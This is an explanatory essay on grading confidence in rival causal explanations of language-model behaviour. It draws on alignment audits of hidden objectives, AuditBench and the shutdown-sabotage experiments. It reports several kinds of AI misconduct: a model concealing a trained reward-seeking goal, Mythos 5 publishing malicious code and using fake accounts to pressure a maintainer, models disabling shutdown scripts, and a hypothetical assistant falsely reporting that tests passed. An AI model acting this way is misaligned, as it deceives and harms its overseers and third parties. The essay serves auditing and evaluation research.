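# Grading confidence in contested explanations of model behaviors

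## Why a benchmark needs recorded causes, and why experts dispute them

A large language model is a program that learns from examples to produce text, and programmers did not write rules for much of what it does. Models flatter their users and invent references, and the community list *Rare LLM behaviours* notes that several GPT-5 models keep bringing goblins into their metaphors. Developers want to find such habits before release. They also want to know what causes a habit, because this helps them predict where else it will appear and what would remove it. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviors and objectives. An auditing method is any procedure or tool that auditors use to find out what a model does and why, such as questioning the model, searching its training data or examining its internal computations.

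Auditing methods can mislead. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a technique that alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the altered models often reported faults they did not have. An auditing benchmark is meant to catch this kind of failure. It is a collection of models with an answer key, and a method scores points when its findings match the key. A simple key lists only what each model does, while a more demanding one also lists why, which is the recorded cause. If the recorded cause is wrong, the benchmark penalizes a method that finds the true cause.

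### Planted behaviors

Most answer keys come from researchers who deliberately trained a behavior into a model, so they know its intended cause. These are planted behaviors, while natural behaviors arise without anyone intending them.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an auditing game on a planted objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how a "red team" first trained a Claude model on documents about 52 fictional errors in reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. One of these fictional errors was giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and the finished model exploited the other five as well. Since the 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favor them, the red team concluded that the model was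 pursuing high reward-model scores. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

Four teams that knew none of this history then investigated. Each had to give a root cause for one odd behavior and list other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the relative performance of four teams, but planting the cause did provide a clear standard for marking their answers.

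AuditBench applies the idea on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as inventing citations on AI safety or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model to deny it. A language model acting as an automated investigator examines each version and submits ten guesses, and another model checks whether any guess matches the planted behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with a tool that generates many fragments of text for the examined model to continue.

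This answer key is narrower than the one in the auditing game, because the investigator only has to name the behavior. It still has gaps, because the original Llama model had quirks of its own, which the researchers did not remove. An investigator can therefore report a real problem and get no credit.

### When a planted label fails a check

Training a model toward an objective does not guarantee that the model acquires it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the auditing-game model on Llama. It went on to exploit the held-out errors when trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but generalized poorly when trained only to imitate high-scoring answers. The researchers intended the same objective both times, and they needed the held-out test to tell the results apart.

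Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ran a separate check on some AuditBench labels. Their auditing method trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behavior, on the theory that a model which already has the behavior will pick it up faster. To test the method they needed models that clearly showed what their labels described. They screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama, against two criteria that they had registered in advance:

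- On prompts designed to trigger the behavior, the model had to show it in more than 50% of responses.
- The model's rate minus the rate of unmodified Qwen3-14B had to have a 95% confidence interval lying wholly above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed were those for flattery, deference to users, self-promotion, secret loyalty to Russia, exploitable reward functions and hidden messages in synthetic data.

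A fail means that the model did not show its documented behavior often enough, or distinctly enough, under these prompts and this automated judge, but the behavior may still be present. For example, a hypothetical model that flatters in 90% of its answers would fail if unmodified Qwen flattered in 80%. A behavior with a narrow trigger fails if the prompts don't set it off, and the judge can miss a subtle slant. Sheshadri and colleagues had run their own check with longer conversations and reported that the Qwen versions do display their behaviors. Their standard was lower, because their main test required only that a model show the behavior more than its untrained original did. Kane and colleagues did not test the 56 Llama models, so the screening provides no direct evidence about them.

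The six fails in 13 show that planted labels need to be checked by measurement, but they should not be read as an error rate for AuditBench. If a model hardly ever displays its documented behavior, an auditing method that reports nothing unusual may be right and still be marked wrong. Such errors in recorded labels are label noise, which better measurement can in principle correct.

### Why natural behaviors are harder

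Many researchers avoid most of this trouble by using only planted behaviors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reasons: when misalignment arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. But planted behaviors are less realistic. Narrow training of the kind used in AuditBench changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, so a method that does well on planted behaviors may do worse on a fault that emerged diffusely over months of ordinary training.

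Researchers can sometimes establish that a natural behavior exists without knowing its cause. Kane and colleagues tested their method on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the score that full training gave for this behavior, and 0% for two control behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger the false claims but none that trigger the other two behaviors, so the method's results could be checked against whether each behavior was present. Neither study provides a recorded cause for the false claims.

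Investigators looked for the causes of two incidents that occurred in 2026 during tests of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to the first test's instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the second test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the model internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and, AISI (2026) reports, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had trained the model to do any of this. Disputes over such cases have four main sources.

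### Missing evidence

Experts have little evidence about what causes most natural behaviors. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to collect more than 1,300 behavior patterns from six open-weight models. One model, asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, answered in Russian. The researchers write that they do not yet have good answers as to why. One expert might suspect the training data and another some feature of the prompt's layout, but so far neither has evidence to support their explanation.

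This problem is worse for commercial models because outsiders rarely see the training data. Even developers with access to it may not find the cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through the company's own models and training data for the origin of Mythos 5's faulty reasoning in the PyPI case. The search found no definitive root cause.

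### Conflicting evidence

In the PyPI incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this in its first report, in July, and described that incident and two others as closer to operational failures. In September the company withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

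The later assessment used a counterfactual test, which changes one suspected cause, holds the rest fixed and measures whether the behavior changes. Researchers edited the evidence shown to the model and restarted it from points in the original record. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. That counts against the explanation that it attacked because it took the target for a simulation. Yet the model did stop when the evidence became unambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to whether the target was real. Anthropic attributed the attack to both biased reasoning and recklessness, which accommodates both results. This explanation is reasonable, but having two parts makes it harder to refute.

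The AISI incident produced a similar disagreement. AISI first said that its analysis gave a "mixed picture" of what the model had understood. Andrew Yoon, an outside researcher at the non-profit CivAI, told LBC that the model had acted with "apparent awareness" that its target was a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found in later experiments that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

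### Different levels of explanation

Experts can also answer different questions without realizing it, because "why did the model do that?" has several meanings. The table compares the planted chocolate habit from the auditing game with the PyPI incident.

| Level | Chocolate in a recipe (planted) | Malicious package on PyPI (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and setting | A user asks for a recipe | The prompt rules out internet access and names no permitted targets; the connection is live |
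| Training | Documents about reward-model errors, then training to exploit them | No single root cause found |
| Internal mechanism | Features tied to reward-model errors are active; switching them on and off changes the behavior | Weak signs that the model's statements did not match its internal state |
| Goal or disposition | Getting high reward-model scores | Biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task |

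All four answers in a column can be true together, so an expert who cites the prompt and another who cites a disposition may not disagree. Much of the public argument over the AISI incident is like this. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices enabled the behavior "to some degree". Cyber Daily reports that the tasks mistakenly had no apparent solution, which in AISI's view pushed the models toward more transgressive attempts. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed to a cause outside the model, telling Scientific American that the failure common to this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

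A real dispute begins when someone claims that a cause at one level makes a cause at another unnecessary. For example, they might argue that any capable model would misbehave in a test like this, so Mythos 5 has no special disposition to explain. This claim can be tested. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The setting evidently matters, since all three models misbehaved, but it cannot explain the gap between them.

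### Different meanings of a word

"Self-preservation" is the standard example of a term that experts define differently. Kane and colleagues trained a model by example to argue against shutting down AI systems, and in describing it they refer to self-preservation disguised as practical concern. They use the word for the kind of text the model was trained to produce. Other researchers call a model self-preserving only if it acts with the goal of continuing to run. A looser definition also covers a model that resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish. Two experts could therefore agree on every observation about a model, and on how it would act in any new situation, but disagree about whether self-preservation explains its behavior. Further experiments will not resolve this until the experts agree on a definition.

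The word "believed" raises the same problem in the Mythos 5 cases. If a model believes whatever its written reasoning asserts, then the model believed it was in a simulation. But if its beliefs are whatever its actions depend on, the restart experiments cast doubt on whether it believed this.

### Three states that "uncertain" would merge

A benchmark that includes natural behaviors has to record doubt, but a single "uncertain" label would cover three quite different situations.

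In the first, the behavior is recorded but nobody has investigated its cause. The Russian answer to the lifeboat question is an example.

In the second case, people have looked and the evidence is weak. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments made newer models less prone to biased reasoning. Adding alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a separate test, which gives this idea some support. It is a candidate explanation, one of the rival accounts that an entry lists. An evidence grade rates how strongly the available studies support an explanation, by stated criteria.

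In the third, the evidence is good but experts still disagree. An entry is contested when informed experts support incompatible explanations after seeing the same evidence. The AISI incident may be an example. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware they were being tested. The incident may not strictly fit the definition, because the two teams worked independently and may have weighed different evidence, and both causes could be at work at once.

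An unexamined behavior needs a first study, and a weakly supported explanation needs a better study. A contested entry needs diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one candidate explanation than under another, or a check that the experts mean the same thing by their words, because more data of the same kind will probably change few minds.

A count of experts also cannot replace the evidence grade. Expert agreement is the extent to which qualified raters, judging separately, reach the same verdict, and they can agree on an explanation that nobody has tested. In July, anyone who relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning could have agreed that it took its targets to be part of a simulation. The restart experiments that cast doubt on this explanation came out in September.

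## Stating the causal claim precisely enough to grade

"The model did it because it wants to keep running" is a typical explanation of a natural behavior, but it can't be graded as it stands because it doesn't specify what the model did, how often, which version did it, or what observation would count against the explanation. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of human-like misalignment, lists four processes that can produce the same outward behavior: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, such as "finish the task", and pursuing a genuine internal goal. People use "wants" for all four, so evidence for any of them can seem to support the explanation.

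Epidemiologists have also debated how specific a cause must be. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports Hernán and Taubman's view that "obesity" is too vague to be a cause, because people can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, with different effects on mortality. On this view, a causal claim needs a specific intervention. The paper objects that this rule would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as hypertension as causes, which they have long done successfully. A benchmark can use a milder rule that lets an entry name a state such as "wants approval" as a cause if it also names a change that should alter the behavior and a result that would refute the claim.

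### The parts of a gradable claim

The entry first needs a behavior with a measured rate. Gupta and colleagues give a template: in setting S, according to evaluator E, behavior B occurs at rate p. The evaluator can change the rate substantially. They re-scored identical responses from research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which model judged and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. Anecdotes are even worse than rates that vary this much. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts how ape-language research relied on anecdotes until Herb Terrace documented every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. Terrace's negative results led funders to withdraw.

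The rate applies only to one version of one model. Mythos 5 and two newer models had widely different rates in Anthropic's PyPI simulation, so an entry that gives a single rate for "Claude" would be wrong for some of them.

A claim also needs a contrast, meaning the alternative that the explanation rules out. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the example of Elizabeth opening a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason for both. Similarly, a drive to complete the task might explain why Mythos 5 attacked something instead of stopping, but not why it attacked a public repository instead of a target inside the test.

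The entry must then specify whether the claim is about the prompt, the training, the internal mechanism or a disposition. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which scores explanations by measuring the effects of prompt edits, states that its explanations are claims about behavior, not about internal computation or training data. For claims about internals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Evidence about outputs alone cannot support the stronger claim that the steps match.

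Finally, the claim needs a test that could refute it. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to absorb contrary data. They define this as a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k measures its complexity. At such a point, no small edit to the explanation improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity. For Anthropic's two-part account of the PyPI attack, an entry would have to name a result that neither biased reasoning nor recklessness could accommodate.

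### One loose claim rewritten as three

Suppose an expert writes this about Model M, an invented coding assistant: "It says the tests passed because it wants approval." The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The entry first describes the behavior. Researchers give 1,000 tasks to version 2 of Model M. In each task, the user says they are counting on good news, and one test fails whatever the model does. In 31% of runs, the model states in its final message that every test passed. A script classifies each run by comparing the final message with the test log. The entry then splits the expert's sentence into three claims.

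| Level | Claim | Contrast | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's remark about good news raises the rate of false reports | The same tasks without the remark | Deleting the remark lowers the rate by less than 5 points |
| Training | Grading the model on its final message alone raised the rate | A copy of the model whose graders also saw the test log | The copy's rate is less than 5 points lower |
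| Disposition | The model reports whatever it expects the user to welcome | A fixed habit of declaring success | The model makes as many false reports of success to users who say they hope to find a failing test |

The evidence for these claims could differ widely. Deleting the remark might cut the rate from 31% to 12%, which would be strong evidence for the prompt claim. For the training claim, the developer may know only that version 1, whose graders did see the log, made fewer false reports. That is weak evidence, because much else changed between the versions. If the model makes just as many false reports of success to users who are looking for bugs, that counts against the disposition claim.

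The expert was right that the user's hopes matter, but "wants approval" explained the reason poorly. The remark may simply make a successful ending seem more likely. A single grade for the original sentence would not separate the correct part from the poor explanation.

### Pearl's three rungs

The example also mixes different kinds of evidence. Researchers deleted the user's remark themselves, whereas they merely observed that version 1 made fewer false reports. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy, often pictured as a ladder with three rungs:

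- Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of y in cases where we observe x. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when someone sets x. Sales records alone cannot tell a shop what will happen if it doubles a price, because past price rises may have happened under different conditions.
- A counterfactual, written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), is the probability that x would have led to y in a case where x′ and y′ actually happened. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question of this kind.

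Evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. Even a controlled trial cannot settle whether aspirin stopped a particular headache, because nobody can rerun that headache without the pill.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about model internals, applies the ladder to refusal, where a model declines a request. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes numbers called activations.

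On the first rung, researchers collect a layer's activations on prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and find that a separate classifier can predict refusal from them. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

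On the second rung, researchers replace the activations with values of their choosing, and the refusal rate changes. They can then claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network could have the same effect. They also don't know whether the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

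A third-rung claim applies only to a single run. For a prompt that did jailbreak the model, it states what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Joshi and colleagues give three steps for establishing such a claim: inferring from the recorded run what else determined the outcome, making the change, and recomputing the output with everything else held fixed. Activation patching, a common technique that overwrites activations with values from another run, performs only the second step. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that most "counterfactual" claims in the field are second-rung results described in third-rung language.

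Models have one advantage over patients. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a neural network and reproduce an experiment perfectly. With the same weights, prompt and random seed, they can replay the run in question, so some third-rung questions seem directly answerable. This works best when the suspected cause is a specific set of numbers or words. It helps less with a belief or a goal, because researchers would first have to agree on which numbers constitute it and what to hold fixed while changing them.

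In the Model M example, deleting the user's remark gives second-rung evidence for a second-rung claim. Comparing versions 1 and 2 gives first-rung evidence for a claim about training, which needs second-rung evidence. An expert who says the remark caused one particular false report is making a third-rung claim, which the drop from 31% to 12% does not establish.

### How often claims are worded too strongly

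Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how often researchers word a claim more strongly than their method supports. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, dating from 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, extracted the claims and used a written codebook to rate each one twice, once for the rung of its method and once for the rung of its wording. Training a classifier on activations counts as association, the first rung, and patching counts as intervention, the second. For wording, "predicts" is on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes" and "the circuit" on the third. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then independently rated the same claims with the same codebook.

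The main result uses the first set of ratings and excludes one claim that rested on conceptual analysis. Of the remaining claims, 53.5% had wording above the method's rung (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", and two rungs for 12.4%, such as a classifier result reported as something the model "encodes". Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the overstatement, since the share was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

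Joshi and colleagues warn against citing this figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The study measured what a reader could take from the wording, regardless of what the authors meant. Authors may write "the circuit" only to name the circuit they found, and the codebook put a hedged claim such as "may encode" on the same rung as an unhedged one. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the share fell to 47.0%.

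The raters were also models. They share much of their training text, so they may share biases, and Joshi and colleagues treat agreement among them as a check on consistency, not validity. People defined the rungs and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers; 84% of the claims needed no correction.

The share depends heavily on the rater and the procedure. Among the seven models, it ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 41.9% with a single fixed prompt, nearly 12 points below its earlier figure. Even the paper is inconsistent about "encodes". Its codebook puts the word on the third rung, but its checklist for practitioners requires only associational evidence for "X encodes Y". The study still shows that strong wording is common, as it is in medicine. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines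 and original studies* found that 27.2% of statements in selected diabetes guidelines did not match the causal strength of the studies they cited.

For a benchmark, the agreement figures are more useful than the headline share. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| What the seven models rated | Krippendorff's alpha | Claims with a unanimous rating |
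|---|---|---|
| The method's rung | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| The claim's rung | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Confidence in the rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 5.9% |

Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance for the two rung ratings, and only the method's rung passed. The models agreed fairly well about what a method can establish, less well about what a sentence claims, and hardly at all about how confident to be. Some of the disagreement about confidence may come from the models using the scale differently, since their average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 5.0. Human experts might agree more. Still, a bare "confidence: 4 out of 5" probably gives a reader little information, so an entry should instead record the method's rung and the claim's rung, with the sentence that led to each rating.

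### When several explanations fit all the evidence

A precise claim on the right rung may still have rivals that no available evidence can exclude. Pearl calls a causal question non-identifiable when the available data and assumptions cannot answer it. More data of the same kind does not help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states that if two accounts agree on all observable evidence but disagree about the thing to be explained, no procedure that uses only this evidence can guarantee picking the true one.

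In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that might carry out the task alone. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid readings each as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The number of explanations was higher in larger networks and lower in networks trained on several tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem of many incompatible explanations to disappear at scale must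 show why.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit that works out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale ran the search under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a claim. Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the claim, 27.1% of pairs still differed. An analyst who used a single combination would not have seen this disagreement. The study covers only one model and one task, and some of the disagreement may come from poor settings rather than from several equally good explanations.

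A claim about goals, such as "the model wants X," always relies on some assumption about the model's competence, and the entry should state that assumption too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone does not reveal both what an agent wants and how well it plans. For example, a chess player who always loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Preferring the simpler account does not solve this problem.

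When nobody can tell rival explanations apart, the entry should record them together as a class. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as the hypotheses that are indistinguishable given the available interactions with the model. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The class depends on which tests people can run. If nobody had tried Model M on users who hope for a failing test, every result so far could fit both the explanation that it seeks approval and the explanation that it habitually declares success. The entry would list both and name the missing test. If only the developer can retrain the model, the developer may be able to rule out explanations that outsiders can't.

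A class of explanations can still earn a high grade. For example, the evidence might strongly support "approval-seeking or a habit of declaring success" over a simple failure to read the test log, even though it doesn't show which of the two is right. The class should include only explanations that address the same contrast at the same level of abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit has different faithful interpretations at different levels of abstraction, and these need not conflict.

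Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. That is reasonable when every explanation in the class implies the same fix, but the explanations for Model M imply different ones. Telling Model M that the user would welcome bad news should reduce the false reports if it seeks approval, but would do nothing if it declares success out of habit. The entry should include such differences, because a developer who picks the wrong explanation will apply a fix that fails.

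## Listing the rival explanations and the evidence that separates them

The two explanations for Model M were easy to compare because someone had already thought of both. With a real behavior the investigator has to find the rivals first, and people tend to stop looking once they have an account that fits. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a procedure to counter this habit in intelligence analysts. He sets it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 handbook. It has eight steps:

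1. List every plausible explanation, ideally with a group of people who think differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, and mark in each cell whether the two are consistent.
4. Reword, merge or add explanations, and set aside evidence that fits them all equally well.
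5. Try to refute each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the best.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Say in advance what observations would change the verdict.

Shutdown resistance makes a good test case, because two groups ran experiments on the same behavior and explained it differently.

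### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behavior, gave language models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The models could run commands on that computer, and some rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

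Critics objected that the models had conflicting orders, because they could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. Palisade responded with clearer prompts, including one that put allowing shutdown above every other instruction. Resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs even though its prompt told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished. Palisade's later paper covers 13 models and reports sabotage in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

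Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar setup and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Compliance was 7% when the prompt did not mention shutdown, 84% when it included an instruction to allow shutdown, and 100% when it also gave that instruction precedence over all others. The noncompliant runs in the first condition were not necessarily sabotage, because a model that only looked around or submitted its answers early also counted as noncompliant.

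Compliance stayed at 100% when the team added that it would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The team then restored the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild one.

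### The candidate explanations

The previous section required an entry to concern one version of one model, so take o3. It has at least five candidate explanations:

- **Unclear priority.** o3 cannot tell which instruction ranks higher and guesses that the task does.
- **Finishing habit.** Training rewarded completed tasks, so o3 tends to finish even when it understands that shutdown ranks higher.
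- **Survival.** o3 avoids shutdown for its own sake, whatever its task.
- **Rogue role.** o3 imitates the AIs that resist shutdown in the stories it learned from.
- **Puzzle.** o3 takes the notice for part of the challenge.

The puzzle explanation came from reading Gemini's reasoning. In 33% of its non-compliant runs without advance instructions about shutdown, the reasoning included speculation about whether the notice was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% in the smaller number of non-compliant runs where the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown. OpenAI does not show users o3's reasoning, so outsiders could not check it for similar speculation. The explanation is therefore neither proven nor disproven for o3. Heuer warns against dropping such explanations early, because analysts then stop looking for evidence that might support them. He advises analysts to ask, before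 writing "there is no evidence", whether they would expect to see any if the explanation were true.

### Filling in the matrix

In the matrix below, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. The ratings are illustrative judgments, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Evidence | Unclear priority | Finishing habit | Survival | Rogue role | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
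| 1. Sabotage in 79 of 100 runs with no instruction about shutdown | C | C | C | C | C |
| 2. Models say they needed to finish the task | C | C | C | C | C |
| 3. No resistance in 500 runs when shutdown clearly takes precedence | C | I | I | I | C |
| 4. The same result with a threat to wipe and replace the model | C | I | I | I | C |
| 5. No resistance in 500 runs when shutdown comes after the task | C | C | I | I | C |
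| 6. More resistance after the warning "you will never run again" | I | I | C | C | C |
| 7. Less resistance when "yourself" becomes "the machine" | I | I | C | C | C |

Heuer recommends working across the rows, one item of evidence at a time. Doing so shows that the most striking number, the 79 sabotaged runs, does not help to choose between the explanations. He compares such evidence to a high temperature, which is a sign that a patient is ill but does not help a doctor identify the illness.

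The models' own accounts don't help separate the explanations either, because a model might cite the task as its reason whatever the real cause. Some of the models Palisade questioned even claimed that their instructions had told them to override the shutdown. In his worked example, Heuer similarly gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing. The first two rows can go into a separate list of evidence considered and set aside.

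The puzzle explanation has no I's, so it ranks first. Unclear priority has two, survival and the rogue role have three each, and the finishing habit has four. But the puzzle explanation has none largely because it is vague. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle might decide that the answer is to dodge the shutdown or to accept it, so almost any result fits the explanation. Heuer calls the count only a rough ranking, since some evidence matters more than other evidence.

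### From counting to likelihood ratios

Heuer also suggests a more exact version, in which each cell contains the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how diagnostic the evidence is between those two explanations. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

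where H₁ and H₂ are explanations and E is the evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 makes them ten times as high. A vague explanation now pays for its vagueness, because it has to divide its probability among all the results it allows.

In the next table, each explanation starts with a 20% chance. The table combines rows 3 and 4, which come from almost the same experiment, and rows 6 and 7, which both concern wording about the model's survival. All the numbers are illustrative.

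| | Unclear priority | Finishing habit | Survival | Rogue role | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear precedence ends resistance (rows 3 and 4) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No resistance after the task (row 5) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wording about survival matters (rows 6 and 7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.060 |
| Probability after the evidence | 51% | 19% | 3% | 6% | 21% |

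The finishing habit ranked last by the count but ranks well ahead of survival by the likelihoods. The count weighted every I equally, even though the precedence result conflicts only moderately with the finishing habit and badly with survival. It also ignored the C's, including the one for accepting shutdown once the task is done, which the finishing habit strongly predicts.

Combining related rows also matters, because entering rows 3 and 4 separately with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of unclear priority from 51% to 76%, even though the second experiment added little. The correct figure for row 4 is P(E₄ | H, E₃), the probability of that result given both the explanation and the result in row 3. A model that has obeyed the ranking once will probably obey it again under most of these explanations, so row 4's likelihood ratios, given row 3, are fairly close to 1. Karvetski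 and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which users of Heuer's method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to notice.

### How much rests on one result

Without the precedence result, confidence in each of the five explanations would be between 18% and 23%. The verdict depends on that result, so it is the evidence most worth checking.

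Finding no resistance in 500 runs is strong evidence, though it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The prompt's wording is a bigger concern. DeepMind's prompt ranked the instructions, but it also told the model not to worry about the math problems, so it may have weakened the model's tendency to finish the task as well as clearing up a confusion. In that case, the result is less surprising under the finishing habit. Raising that one cell from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the finishing habit from 19% to 32%. DeepMind also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup, and they worked less well than DeepMind's prompt, so the result may hold only for some clear wordings. Confidence in each row also depends on the quality of the study behind it, which needs its own grade.

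Starting probabilities also affect the result. Someone who began with 60% on survival and 10% on each of the other explanations would end at 15% for survival after the same evidence. Someone who began at 20% would end at 3%. They would still disagree, but both would be much less confident in survival than when they started. Nobody has a record of how often each kind of cause turns out to be right, so an entry should show the results for several starting points.

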